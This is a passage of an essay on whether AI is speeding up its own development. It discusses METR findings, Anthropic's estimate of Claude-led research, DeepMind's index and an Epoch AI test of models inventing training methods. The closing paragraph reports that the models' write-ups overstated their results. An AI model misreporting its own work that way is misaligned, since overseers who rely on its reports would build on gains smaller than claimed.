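Suppose a 10% improvement in the models supplies 30% more labour. Experiments have to wait for computers, so total effort rises by only 12%, which brings a further improvement of 8%. The ratio of each improvement to the one before it, *k*, is then 0.8, and successive improvements shrink. With enough computers, effort would rise by the full 30% and bring a further improvement of 20%, so *k* would be 2 and successive improvements would grow. The supply of chips alone can therefore determine whether progress stalls or accelerates.

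Davidson thinks METR's findings make the link from models to labour look much stronger than he expected. They also count against the view that faster labour is useless without faster growth in computing power, because progress sped up without that faster growth. Computing power may still become a bottleneck later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Davidson concludes that continued acceleration has become more likely but that it "could go either way".

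Lifland and colleagues are more confident. All of them now expect that AI will probably become good enough at research in 2027 that a company would prefer it to a team of the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, the one who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, so their forecast is not independent evidence that AI tools greatly speed up their own progress.

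### Who leads the research

Tyler predicted that machines would take over gradually, and Anthropic's figures fit that so far. In September 2026, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's models. But this six-month rise was much faster than the decades-long change Tyler had in mind for refactoring tools.

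The reply to Tyler in the original dispute applies less now, because machines are writing many of the little steps themselves. They have not taken over the most important part of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

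This is the best evidence against a strong loop, but a steady rate doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI may have supplied the extra effort needed to keep the rate steady. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been describing newer work than the October report did, but a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

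Epoch AI tested whether models could supply the ideas as well as the code. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

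Epoch AI's result supports Yudkowsky's distinction between carrying out improvements and finding them. It doesn't show that AI fails to speed up research, because the models had to work alone, while a researcher at Anthropic can pick the idea and leave the experiments to Claude. It does suggest that removing the researcher would have lowered the quality of the ideas. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, so anyone who had followed Tyler's prediction and stopped checking them would have based the next round of research on gains smaller than reported.
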